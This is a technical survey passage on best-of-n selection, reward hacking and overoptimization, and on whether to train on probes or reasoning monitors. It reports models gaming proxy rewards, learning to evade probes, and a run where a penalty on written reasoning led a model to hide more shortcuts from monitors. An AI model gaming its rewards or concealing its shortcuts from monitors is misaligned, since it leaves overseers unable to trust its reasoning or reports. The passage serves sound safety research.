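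Normal and heavy-tailed errors are idealizations, but best-of-n depends only on how the score ranks the answers, so a simpler description covers every case. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of answers at score percentile u. The winner's percentile has density n u^(n−1), as the previous section showed, so

expected quality = ∫ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du.

Suppose quality equals the score percentile, except that the top 5% of answers have a quality of zero. They might share a trick that fools the reward model. The integral then stops at 0.95 and gives

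expected quality = (n / (n + 1)) × 0.95^(n+1).

| n | Average score percentile | Chance that the winner is in the top 5% | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 67 | 10% | 0.57 |
| 4 | 80 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 8 | 89 | 34% | 0.56 |
| 16 | 94 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 50 | 98 | 92% | 0.07 |

The score keeps rising as n grows, but quality peaks at n = 4 and falls below that of a single sample by n = 16. An ordinary test of the scorer would probably miss this problem, because the score ranks 90% of random pairs correctly.

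Making the fault rarer helps less than one might expect. If only the top 1% of answers are worthless, the peak moves to about n = 10, with a quality of 0.81, and quality falls to 0.59 by n = 50. For small faults in this example, the best n is roughly one divided by the square root of the faulty share, so making the fault a hundred times rarer raises the best n only about tenfold.

### How often quality can change direction

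Khalaf and colleagues proved that average quality changes direction at most once as a decoder's setting increases. Their theorem applies to decoders with a single setting, such as n, where raising the setting consistently shifts probability toward higher score percentiles. It requires only that true quality be bounded. Which of the four shapes the curve takes depends on how quality changes at the two ends of the score range.

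| Quality near the lowest scores | Quality near the highest scores | Average quality as optimization pressure grows |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with the score | Rises with the score | Improves throughout |
| Rises with the score | Falls with the score | Improves, then declines (reward hacking) |
| Falls with the score | Rises with the score | Declines, then improves ("reward grokking") |
| Falls with the score | Falls with the score | Declines throughout |

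Khalaf and colleagues call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but the name overstates the result. In one of the theorem's four cases, true reward never declines, and the theorem doesn't imply that a given reward model falls into one of the other three. In slides for the same work, they describe the result more accurately, writing that true reward has "at most one extremum".

The theorem also needs a stronger condition than bounded quality. Suppose quality is 1 between the 50th and 95th percentiles and above the 99.9th, and 0 everywhere else. Average quality is then 0.45 at n = 1, 0.76 at n = 4, 0.10 at n = 100 and 0.63 at n = 1,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof fails because it applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with n.

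Gui and colleagues prove that in best-of-n, the curve of average quality against n can't have more turning points than Q(u), the curve of quality against score percentile. If Q has one turning point, the best-of-n curve therefore has at most one, and if Q never falls, neither does average quality. The best-of-n curve can have fewer turning points than Q because selection can smooth them out. It can also miss a turn because n starts at 1. For instance, if quality begins to fall at a low percentile, even two samples can be worse than one.

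This matters to anyone who looks for the best n by increasing it until quality drops. If quality has only one peak, the first drop marks the best setting. In the example with two turns, a search up to n = 100 would find the peak at n = 4 but miss the later recovery, which eventually exceeds that peak because the answers with the very highest scores are good.

### Coverage and the limits of average accuracy

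Developers often judge a scorer by its average accuracy on ordinary answers. Huang and colleagues, who ran the best-of-8,192 tests on mathematics problems, prove that this is not enough to guarantee good selection. The result also depends on coverage, which describes how readily the base model produces the answers that a decoder should return. For a target distribution q over answers, they measure it by

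C = average of q(y) / π(y), for answers y drawn from q,

where π is the base model's distribution. A larger C means worse coverage. Suppose the target returns only correct answers, in the same proportions as the base model. If the base model is right 5% of the time, C is 20, and if it is right 1% of the time, C is 100.

Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the proxy score, measured on answers from the base model. Huang and colleagues prove that for any decoder that samples and scores answers, there are cases in which its average quality falls short of the target's by at least

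¼ × ε × √C.

With ε = 0.02 and quality measured from 0 to 1, the shortfall is 0.05 at C = 100 and 0.25 at C = 2,500, so the same average error does more damage when good answers are rare. An average over ordinary answers gives little weight to the rare good ones, even though scoring those correctly matters most for decoding.

Best-of-n has a further weakness. It can make any answer up to n times as likely, so the mean squared error among the winners can be as much as n times its value among ordinary answers. In the top-5% example, the mean squared error is 0.048 for a random answer and 0.177 for the best of four, close to the limit of 0.19. Ignoring constant factors, the bound that Huang and colleagues prove for best-of-n is

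shortfall ≤ C log(1/ε) / n + ε√n.

As n grows, the first term shrinks because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second term grows because selection increasingly favors answers that the scorer overrates. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the second term does grow, and they propose a more pessimistic selection rule to avoid this.

These are worst-case results, so they don't predict a decline for any particular scorer. Suppose a scorer is perfect except on one answer in 10,000, which is wrong but scores higher than any right answer. Best-of-100 returns such an answer 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 does so 63% of the time. Average accuracy doesn't measure this risk, because a scorer that rated those wrong answers far too low could have the same root-mean-square error without harming selection.

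### Ranking the answers that pass a safety filter

In many systems, a safety model first rejects answers that look harmful, and a reward model then picks the best of the rest. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study what happens when the safety model lets a few unsafe answers through. The reward model may score these answers highly, so a larger pool of answers can make the system less safe even though the safety model is equally strict with every answer.

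The paper's central result compares how often safe and unsafe answers pass the filter with high rewards. For a sampled answer, let A(t) be the probability that it is safe, passes the filter and has a reward above t. Let B(t) be the probability that it is unsafe and meets the same two conditions. In a pool of n answers, the expected numbers of safe and unsafe answers that meet these conditions are n × A(t) and n × B(t). Suppose t can be chosen for each n so that, as n grows, n × A(t) shrinks to zero while n × B(t) grows without limit. Then the chance of returning an unsafe answer approaches 100%, because a large pool will almost certainly have many unsafe answers that pass the filter with rewards above t, and no safe ones.

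More search can make an unsafe result likely even when very few samples are unsafe answers that pass the filter. If 1% of samples are unsafe answers that pass the filter and outscore every safe one, the decoder returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time with 100 samples and at least 99% with 500.

Wachi and colleagues demonstrate the effect in a toy problem. Safe answers that pass the filter make up 39% of samples and have a quality of 0.8. Unsafe answers that pass make up 1% and have a quality of 0.2. The filter correctly rejects the rest. The reward equals quality plus a normally distributed error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

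With one sample, 2.3% of the answers returned are unsafe. With 8,192 samples, 99.96% are unsafe, and average quality falls from 0.79 to 0.20. The large pool contains about 3,200 safe answers and about 80 unsafe ones, but the best unsafe answer scores about 2.6, while the best safe answer scores about 1.5. Picking at random among the answers that pass keeps the unsafe share near its starting level. When Wachi and colleagues gave safe and unsafe answers the same error of 0.2, the unsafe share fell to zero by 32 samples. The larger errors on unsafe answers therefore caused the failure, since a large pool helped once those errors were removed.

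Wachi and colleagues also tested real models on 714 harmful requests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each, and the safety model Llama Guard 3 filtered them. The researchers ranked the same filtered answers with two reward models, Beaver and Skywork, and used a different classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark, to determine which of the selected answers were really unsafe. The rates exclude cases where the filter rejected every answer.

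| | One answer | 256 answers, ranked by Beaver | 256 answers, ranked by Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers returned | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| No safe answer had passed the filter | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe answer outscored every safe one | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |

A larger pool nearly always contained a safe answer, so a perfect ranking would have cut the unsafe rate to 1.6%. But Beaver ranked an unsafe answer above every safe one so often that the unsafe rate rose. Skywork did this less than half as often, and the unsafe rate fell. The score distributions match the theory, since the highest Beaver scores were relatively more common among unsafe answers and the highest Skywork scores among safe ones.

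With Beaver, the proxy reward rose as the pool grew, but the answers scored lower when GPT-5 mini graded them for both safety and usefulness. The unsafe rate also rose with a different filter, from 12.1% to 14.8%. The exact rates are uncertain because HarmBench's classifier also makes mistakes. The contrast between the reward models is more reliable, since the answers, the filter and the safety labels were identical.

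### What decides the direction

Whether another sample helps depends on how quality changes with the score among the answers that selection is about to reach. Gui and colleagues express this exactly. Going from n samples to n + 1 changes expected quality by

∫ uⁿ (1 − u) dQ(u),

where dQ(u) is the change in quality at percentile u. The weight uⁿ(1 − u) is largest at u = n/(n + 1). The step from 4 to 5 samples therefore depends most on changes in quality around the 80th percentile, and the step from 100 to 101 on changes around the 99th.

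In the top-5% example, quality rises with the score up to the 95th percentile and collapses above it. The fourth sample raises average quality by 0.049 through the rise and lowers it by 0.041 through the collapse. The fifth adds 0.032 and subtracts 0.039, so average quality starts to fall well before the typical winner comes from the top 5%.

The quality curve depends on the base model, scorer and task, and changing any of them can reverse its direction. Gui and colleagues showed this with 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500. Accuracy showed no clear decline when a reward model called Tulu received both the question and the answer, but when it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at n = 256. Quality among the top-scoring 1% of answers also dropped from above the pool's average to below it.

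The decline was no longer clear when the input included a masked question in the usual place, which suggests that the unfamiliar format contributed more to the decline than the missing information did. On the easier GSM8K problems, removing the question produced no clear decline.

Gui and colleagues also examined 65 combinations of task and reward model in public data on mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. Failures at the top of the score range were rare and occurred only in programming. But the data contain only 32 answers per question, too few to learn much about the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against assuming that a curve still rising at the largest pool tested will keep rising.

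## Selecting with a signal compared with training on it

Best-of-n leaves the base model unchanged, so a misleading score affects only the answer being selected. If developers use the same score as a training reward, it changes the model's weights, so a scoring error can affect every later answer. Training on an internal signal has a further problem, because it can change the activations used to compute the score.

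### How common a rare flaw can become

A decoder can return an answer only if the answer is in the pool. If the base model produces a certain flaw with probability p, the chance that a pool of n answers contains it is

1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ n × p.

At n = 100, a flaw that appears once in a million samples therefore reaches the user at most once in 10,000 answers, however high it scores. This limit gives little protection against common flaws, such as the one that affected 5% of answers in the previous section's example.

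Training can go further because its gains accumulate. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyse a reward of 1 for the final answer that most samples agree on and 0 for any other. One full round of KL-penalized training with such a reward multiplies the odds of the rewarded answers by exp(β), and the next round starts from the result. If a faulty scorer gave a reward of 1 to the one-in-a-million flaw and 0 to everything else, then at β = 1 the flaw's probability would be about 2% after 10 rounds, 55% after 14 and 99.8% after 20. Actual training would take longer, because each gradient update covers only part of a round.

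A KL penalty measured from the original model rather than the latest version stops this compounding. It limits the total factor to exp(β), which at β = 4.6 is the same hundredfold limit as best-of-100. Training also can't reward a flaw until the flaw appears in a sample. A run that draws 100,000 samples has only a 10% chance of sampling a one-in-a-million flaw, although rewarding similar but more common mistakes may make the flaw more likely during the run.

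### Training on selected answers

Developers often combine selection and training by running best-of-n on many prompts, fine-tuning the model on the selected outputs, and perhaps repeating the process with the new model. The fine-tuning changes the weights to favor outputs that score well on the signal, even though each step looks like harmless selection.

The earlier percentile formula shows how quickly this compounds. The winner of n samples falls below percentile u with probability u^n. If the fine-tuned model reproduced the winners' distribution exactly, its own best-of-n winner would fall below u with probability (u^n)^n, the same as for best-of-n² from the original model. After k such rounds, the model's ordinary samples would match best-of-n^k from the original model. The table gives the results for a one-in-a-million flaw that outscores every other answer, with n = 100.

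| Rounds of selection and fine-tuning | Share of ordinary samples with the flaw |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | Almost 100% |

Three rounds of selection and fine-tuning need 300 samples per prompt, while selection alone would need a million to get the same result. In practice, the flaw could disappear after the first round, because only one in 10,000 selected outputs has it and a small fine-tuning set would probably include none of those.

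Selection can pass on a harmless style just as it can pass on a flaw. Researchers have begun to measure such effects. For example, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for identifying which training pressures make a given trait more common.

### Probes as scores

A probe turns activations into a score with very little computation. The simplest kind calculates

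score = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the activation vector at a chosen layer and position, σ is the logistic function, and w and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples. Researchers usually judge a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A probe scores a text from the model's activations, which depend on both the text and the network's weights. A decoder that selects with the probe can change only the text, while training can also change how the network represents it, so an identical text may score higher after training. Developers can prevent this by applying the probe to the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the text. Training can still exploit the probe's errors through the text, as it can with an ordinary reward model.

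A probe can be accurate even if the model makes little use of what the probe reads. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, and examined a probe for truthfulness in it. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into many separate features, then ranked the features once by how closely each lined up with the probe and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

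They then removed features from the activations while the model answered. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with about 6% for the same number of features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random ones. The features specific to the probe moved the probe's reading about five times as far as the shared ones did.

This mismatch may not matter for selection, since a probe only has to rank the candidates well. In training, it leaves room for a model to change what the probe measures while keeping most of its behaviour. The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show how readily a model would do that. The probe's direction as a whole did affect behaviour, and removing the shared features mostly turned "true" into "false" without making the model more honest.

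### The same probe as selector and reward

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes both to select answers and to train a model. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, wanted Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims in long factual answers. Their system works as follows:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer and another estimates which are false.
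2. For each suspect claim, the model decides whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes a response.
3. A third or fourth probe scores the retraction or correction. In training, the reward multiplies this score by the base model's own ratings of whether the response is readable and on topic.
4. When answering users, the system samples several responses, chooses the action by majority vote, and keeps the response with the highest probe score.

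The researchers trained the probes on labels from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web. During training, the reward probes read the activations of the frozen base model. Computing the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 to have Gemini judge every response.

With 32 samples per correction, the full system reduced false claims by 58%. Of those 58 points, 10 came from the trained model making fewer false claims before any correction, 13 came from fixing claims, and 35 came from inserting the corrections as the model wrote its answer, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. The untrained model with the same monitoring and inserted corrections reduced false claims by about 31%, so roughly half the benefit did not depend on training.

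Selecting responses with the probes worked well by itself. The share of successful corrections kept rising as Prasad and colleagues increased n to 256, using responses from the untrained model. At n = 256, selecting with the probes did nearly 15 percentage points better than asking the same model to grade its responses in words.

The probes also seemed to keep working after training, since success rates were essentially the same whether the reward probes were run on the base model's activations or the trained model's. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as before, 63.4 compared with 63.6, so it hadn't improved by saying less. These results are encouraging, but the comparison of activations used one training run, and Gemini supplied both the probe labels and the final grades. Any mistake Gemini makes consistently would count as a success in both training and evaluation.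 Prasad and colleagues checked labels by hand to reduce this risk, and they accept that longer training might still teach a model to evade the probes.

Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) found a much sharper contrast in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a student project for a Stanford reinforcement learning course. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A program can check every answer exactly. After ordinary training on the program's results, a linear probe on the model's activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.98.

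Keeping the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. The students then continued training with the probe's score as the only reward. The table shows two runs, one starting from the model on which they had fitted the probe and the other from an earlier version.

| Training step | Probe score, same model | Accuracy, same model | Probe score, earlier model | Accuracy, earlier model |
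|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 57% | 0.47 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 58% | 0.86 | 19% |
| 40 | 0.69 | 53% | 0.96 | 22% |
| 60 | 0.95 | 39% | 0.99 | 20% |
| 99 | 0.99 | 32% | 0.99 | 17% |

In the first run, accuracy held steady for about 30 steps before falling, so a short run would have looked safe. In the second, the probe was already scoring a model unlike the one it came from, and accuracy fell immediately. The probe had learned to associate a tidy, methodical writing style with correct answers. In the second run, the model adopted that style in every answer, and the link between style and correctness almost disappeared.

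Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that a probe becomes less safe the more directly it drives training. Two of their other experiments fit this view. In one, they multiplied the probe's score by the checker's verdict. In the other, they generated eight answers per puzzle, used the probe to select four for training, and rewarded those using only the checker. Neither run collapsed, but both kept the checker in the reward, so we can't tell whether limiting the probe's role or keeping a correct reward prevented the collapse. In the second experiment, the model averaged 0.91 attempted answers per response, compared with 1.83 after ordinary training, while accuracy barely changed.

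Several things could explain why the Goodfire and Stanford results differ. Goodfire's probes read a frozen model, while the students regularly updated the copy that their probe read. Goodfire also added rewards for readable, relevant text and used probes that weigh activations from many tokens, while the students used a linear probe at one position. Linear probes may be easier to evade. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) reports that a study by Gupta and Jenner found that models learned to evade linear probes in reinforcement learning, but that probes using attention were more robust. The models also differed in size by a factor of 24. The students repeated the selection test on a model three times as large, and selection gained 8.6 points, but they did not repeat the training test.

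### Training a model to be less toxic

Wehner and Fritz tested a gentler way to train with probes. For each of 10,000 toxic online comments, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote five replies. A probe marked the least and most toxic replies, and the researchers trained the model to prefer the least toxic one to the most toxic one. For comparison, they repeated this with a text classifier in place of the probe. They then fitted new probes to each trained model to see whether toxicity was still readable from its activations.

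| Training signal | Toxic replies | AUROC of newly trained probes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | Not reported |
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 |

Training with the probes reduced toxicity without making it harder to detect, but detection was worse after training with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to distinguish the probe's preferred replies from its rejected ones favors keeping the features that the probe reads. The test was also mild, because the probe ranked replies from the original model only once, before training began. The model therefore couldn't try new replies during training and learn which ones evaded the probe.

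The comparison of toxicity rates favours the text classifier, because the same classifier measured the final rates. Each rate comes from only 100 prompts and one training run, and the difference between using one probe and using ten is a single reply.

In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on toxic comments and added the probe's score as a penalty, with gradients passing through the probe into the model. Toxic replies rose from 22% to 35% with the penalty and to 38% without it, so the more direct method helped very little. The probes used in training became slightly less accurate, but newly trained probes still had an AUROC of at least 0.96.

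### Confidence as a training reward

Confidence measures are attractive as rewards because they need no labels. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five internal rewards, tuning the settings for each. With majority voting as the reward, accuracy at first rose as fast as it did in training on the correct answers, but later it fell while the reward kept rising.

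The failures resemble those of decoders that search for outputs with high scores on the same measures. Rewarding an answer's total probability made answers too short, much as exact search had produced empty translations. Rewarding the average log-probability per token, or low entropy, led to repetition. Yet average log-probability had been useful for selecting answers in the tests by Talwar and colleagues. The models and problems differ between the studies, but this suggests that a score can be good enough to choose among a few answers and still fail as a reward.

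Self-certainty and majority voting lasted longest, declining gradually without collapsing within one pass through the training problems. He et al. attribute self-certainty's slower decline to its formula, which pushes less aggressively toward particular tokens. Still, nearly all the settings they tried eventually did worse, and even a run combining the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

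Their theory explains why the model's starting point matters so much. If the most common answer stays the same throughout training and every update makes it more likely, the model ends up giving that answer every time. When they trained on 25 problems one at a time, the model's greedy answer changed between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, training made the answer that was already most likely even more likely.

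For a single question, majority voting over enough samples would return the same answer without any training. The n-fold limit doesn't protect against a confident mistake, because that mistake is already common among the samples. Unlike a vote, a weight update can also change the model's answers to other questions, for better or worse. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained on six problems where the favoured answer was mostly wrong, and the model went from wrong to right on two problems it had not trained on.

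### An accidental penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read this text, or have another model read it, to check whether the model is cheating on a task. Like activations, the text raises the question of whether a signal remains useful for monitoring once developers train on it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If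 the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

A comparable run, in which the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, gives some evidence about the cause. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. The affected run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Google now cites it as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

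### The dispute over training on internal signals

Critics argue that this kind of training deprives developers of evidence they need. A model can satisfy a detector of bad behaviour either by behaving better or by behaving badly in ways the detector misses. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), an overview of the debate, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 version of the argument: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." It also quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who in 2025 called training on interpretability tools "The Most Forbidden Technique". On this view, developers should train only on a model's final output and reserve every method of inspecting its reasoning for finding out what went wrong.

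Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, adds an analysis of incentives. Suppose breaking a safety rule earns an extra reward g, and a monitor catches the violation with probability d and imposes a penalty c. Breaking the rule raises the expected reward whenever

g > d × c.

With g = 1 and c = 5, violations raise the expected reward if the monitor's detection rate, d, is below one in five. Training may therefore raise the reward by lowering d, and Baum argues that more training can make a model less safe as a result. A better monitor helps, but the incentive to avoid detection remains. The analysis describes which behaviour the reward favours, but a real training run may not find that behaviour. In Goodfire's experiment, correcting its claims was apparently easier for the model to learn than evading the probes.

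One argument for research is that developers already train on imperfect signals. People and reward models judge outputs by how good they look, so they also favour bad answers that look good. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, quoted in the overview, argues that whether internal signals are worse is an empirical question. Internal signals could also supply information that outputs lack, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognized a test. The overview recommends training on some signals and keeping others for evaluation, and its author suspects that a strong and varied set may be safe to train on.

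In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, MacDermott (2025) imagines developers with many ideas for training an AI. Only 10% of these ideas produce an aligned AI, meaning one with the goals its developers intended. They have a test that 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones pass. If the developers add the test to the training objective and misaligned AIs can easily learn to pass it, an AI that passes is still only about 10% likely to be aligned.

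Suppose the developers instead train without the test, discard any AI that fails it, and start again with another idea. The chance that an attempt produces an aligned AI that passes is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the chance that it produces a misaligned AI that passes is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. An AI that passes is therefore 50% likely to be aligned. The developers would need between five and six attempts on average to get an AI that passes.

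He compares this to trying to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Asking strangers, without warning, to translate a sentence works well, but announcing the test and the prize on a poster invites people who speak no French to look up the translation.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that test results don't guide the search for training ideas. MacDermott acknowledges that developers normally use validation results to decide what to try next, which lets some information about the test influence their choices. He also accepts that validation achieves little if good training ideas are rare and tests are weak. If 1% of ideas produce an aligned AI, and aligned AIs are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the test, an AI that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter on the post pointed out that the ideas may succeed or fail together, in which case trying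 another one helps less.

Best-of-n differs from the kind of selection MacDermott describes. A decoder that samples until an answer passes a fixed test returns a random passing answer, so its reliability doesn't fall with the number of attempts. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring answer, and a larger pool tends to produce a higher top score, in the range where errors may be worst. Keeping a detector out of training therefore avoids one kind of exploitation but doesn't make every way of selecting with it safe.

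*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy?*, a reply to MacDermott, rejects a strict division between training signals and validation signals because ordinary training objectives already contain many rough proxies for alignment. It argues that developers should train on some proxies and hold out others, since the held-out proxies determine how well developers can measure alignment later.

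The experiments so far are too mixed to justify a general ban on training on internal signals or general confidence in it. Training on a probe's score ruined accuracy in the Stanford project, but probes remained useful in the Goodfire and toxicity experiments. None of these studies trained a model with a strong incentive to hide what it was doing, which is the case that most worries opponents.

### Where gradient steps during generation belong

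Decoders that take repeated gradient steps leave the weights unchanged, as best-of-n does, but they can exceed the n-fold limit, as training can. When the score comes from a probe, it also matters whether the steps change the activations that the probe takes as input.

| Procedure | Changes the weights | Limited to n times the base probability | Can change the probe's reading without changing the text |
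|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | No | Yes | No |
| Gradient steps on the text, read afresh by the unmodified model | No | No | No |
| Gradient steps on the activations the probe reads | No | No | Yes |
| Training with the probe on a frozen model | Yes | No | No |
| Training with the probe on the changing model | Yes | No | Yes |

The third row describes the riskiest way to use a probe during generation. A linear probe's score rises fastest along its weight vector w, whatever the question. If w has length 1, moving the activations six units along it can raise the probe's estimate from 5% to 95%, whether or not the answer is right.

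Yeung and Ramaswamy ran a close equivalent of this test by pushing their original model's activations along the probe's direction just before the model answered. Compared with a push of the same size in a random direction, this changed accuracy by between −7 and +2 percentage points across three strengths. It gave no consistent benefit, although the same probe had added 12 points as a selector. After training on the probe's score, the same push beat a random one by 8 points at one strength, which they take as a sign that training had connected the direction to the model's behaviour. However, that difference is about eight of the 97 test cases, and at the largest strength the push did worse than a random one.

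A decoder avoids this shortcut if it converts its changes into text and runs the unmodified model on that text before the probe scores it. The decoder can still find text that fools the probe. Letting the base model rewrite most of the answer, as ∇-Reasoner does, reduces that risk.

Test-time training goes further than these decoders by updating the weights on the questions the model is about to answer. He and colleagues consider this a safe use of internal rewards for small sets of questions, because the changes to the model stay local. Their experiment shows that training on even six problems can affect answers to other questions, so discarding the updated weights afterwards would be a sensible precaution.

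## Choosing how hard to optimize and checking for exploitation

After choosing a decoder and a proxy score, developers must decide how much optimization pressure to apply. The right amount depends on how good the highest-scoring answers actually are, which developers can learn only by measuring their quality. Best-of-n is the easiest case because one number, n, sets the pressure and the candidates don't depend on the score.

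### Collecting a calibration set

A calibration set contains prompts, many sampled answers to each, and two scores for every answer. The first is the proxy score, and the second comes from a better evaluator, such as a program that checks answers, a person, or a model that needs too much compute to run for every user. The decoder must never optimize the second score, because it could then exploit the evaluator's errors too. The prompts should resemble those the system will receive, and the base model should generate the answers with the settings it will use in practice.

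A single pool of M answers gives an estimate for every n up to M. Rank the pool by proxy score from lowest to highest. If the decoder drew n answers at random from the pool, the answer with rank k would win with probability

choose(k − 1, n − 1) / choose(M, n),

where choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. Multiplying each answer's true quality by this probability and adding the results gives the expected quality of best-of-n.

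The top answer in a pool of M wins with probability n/M. With M = 200 and n = 100, it wins half the time and the runner-up wins a quarter of the time, so the estimate for that prompt depends mostly on two answers. At n = 20, the top answer wins only 10% of the time. Developers considering large n therefore need much larger pools, or many prompts to average over.

The comparison has to be between answers to the same prompt. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites an audit of best-of-4 selection on 5,000 prompts, in which the overall correlation between a judge's scores and the labels greatly overstated how well the judge could select among answers. Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts, as it did for the confidence scores that Zhou and colleagues studied.

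Developers should also set aside some prompts while choosing a setting, then use them to get a fairer estimate of the chosen setting's quality. Choosing the best of many settings creates another winner's curse, because the winning setting probably scored well partly by luck on the prompts used to choose it.

### Plotting both scores and reading the winners

The next step is to plot the average proxy score and the average true quality against the setting that controls optimization strength, such as n, a guidance weight or the number of steps. If true quality levels off while the proxy score keeps rising, further search wastes computation. If true quality falls, the decoder has passed its hacking threshold. Separate plots for each kind of task are useful because gains on one can hide losses on another.

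Detecting a small change in accuracy requires many prompts. With 300 prompts and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points, so a two-point drop could easily be chance. Comparing two settings on the same prompts reduces this uncertainty.

Someone should then read the highest-scoring answers, especially those that the evaluator rates poorly, and compare them with random answers to the same prompts. If the high-scoring answers are more often very short, repetitive, full of symbols or missing a final answer, the decoder is probably exploiting that trait. An average score would show that quality fell but would not identify the cause.

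### Finding the setting with HedgeTune

HedgeTune, an algorithm by Khalaf and colleagues, automates the choice of setting. It converts each proxy score to a percentile u, pairs it with the answer's true quality Q(u), and finds the setting at which a little more pressure neither raises nor lowers average quality. For best-of-n, this happens when

∫ Q(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0.

The factor 1 + n log u is positive above u = exp(−1/n) and negative below it. At n = 4, for example, one more sample makes answers above roughly the 78th percentile more likely and the others less likely. At the best n, the quality gained from answers above the threshold equals the quality lost from those below it.

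Soft best-of-n, which draws from the pool with weights exp(λu), has a simpler condition for the best λ. At that λ, score and true quality are uncorrelated among the answers the decoder returns. This generalizes the condition δ = 0 from the discussion of sharpening and contrastive decoding to any score.

In the earlier example, quality equals the score percentile except in the top 5%, where it is zero. The best-of-n condition becomes

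1 / (n(n + 1)) = −log 0.95,

which gives n = 3.94. HedgeTune rounds this to 4. The table compares lowering n with softening the selection from a large pool.

| Decoder | Answers generated | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 1 | 0.45 |
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.62 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 3.5 | 4.5 on average | 0.60 |
| Soft best-of-50, λ = 4.6 | 50 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary best-of-50 | 50 | 0.07 |

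Softening gives good results with the pool of 50, but lowering n works slightly better and needs far fewer answers. The softened decoder returns one of the worthless top answers about 21% of the time, compared with 19% for best-of-4, and its average percentile is no higher. Doubling either setting from its best value lowers the average percentile by about 0.06. Softening makes more sense when the system has already generated a large pool for another purpose, such as voting, or when even best-of-2 optimizes too strongly.

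HedgeTune's result needs checking against the plot, because a marginal gain of zero can mark the lowest point of a curve that falls and then rises. There can also be several points where the marginal gain is zero, since the theorem that average quality turns at most once doesn't hold for every scorer. If quality rises throughout, there is no such point, and the computing budget sets n.

The method needs true-quality scores only once. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from a language model judge or a more powerful reward model. When developers have only preference data, they recommend an ordinary search over settings. Developers then use one setting for every prompt, although the best n may differ between prompts. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know where overoptimization begins for an individual prompt.

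A calibration becomes outdated when the answers or the way they are ranked changes. This can happen with a new version of the base model, reward model or safety filter, or with a different sampling temperature, prompt format or mix of tasks. Gui and colleagues saw a decline appear when they changed only the reward model's input. Developers can detect the problem with little extra work by having the evaluator regularly score a few selected answers alongside random ones from the same pools. If the selected answers lose their advantage, the developers need to recalibrate.

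### Pessimistic selection

Lowering n reduces the risk from scoring errors, but it also leaves fewer chances of sampling a good answer. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a method they call inference-time pessimism. It replaces the KL penalty with one based on χ² divergence:

χ² = ½ × average of ( q(y)/π(y) − 1 )², for answers y drawn from the base model π.

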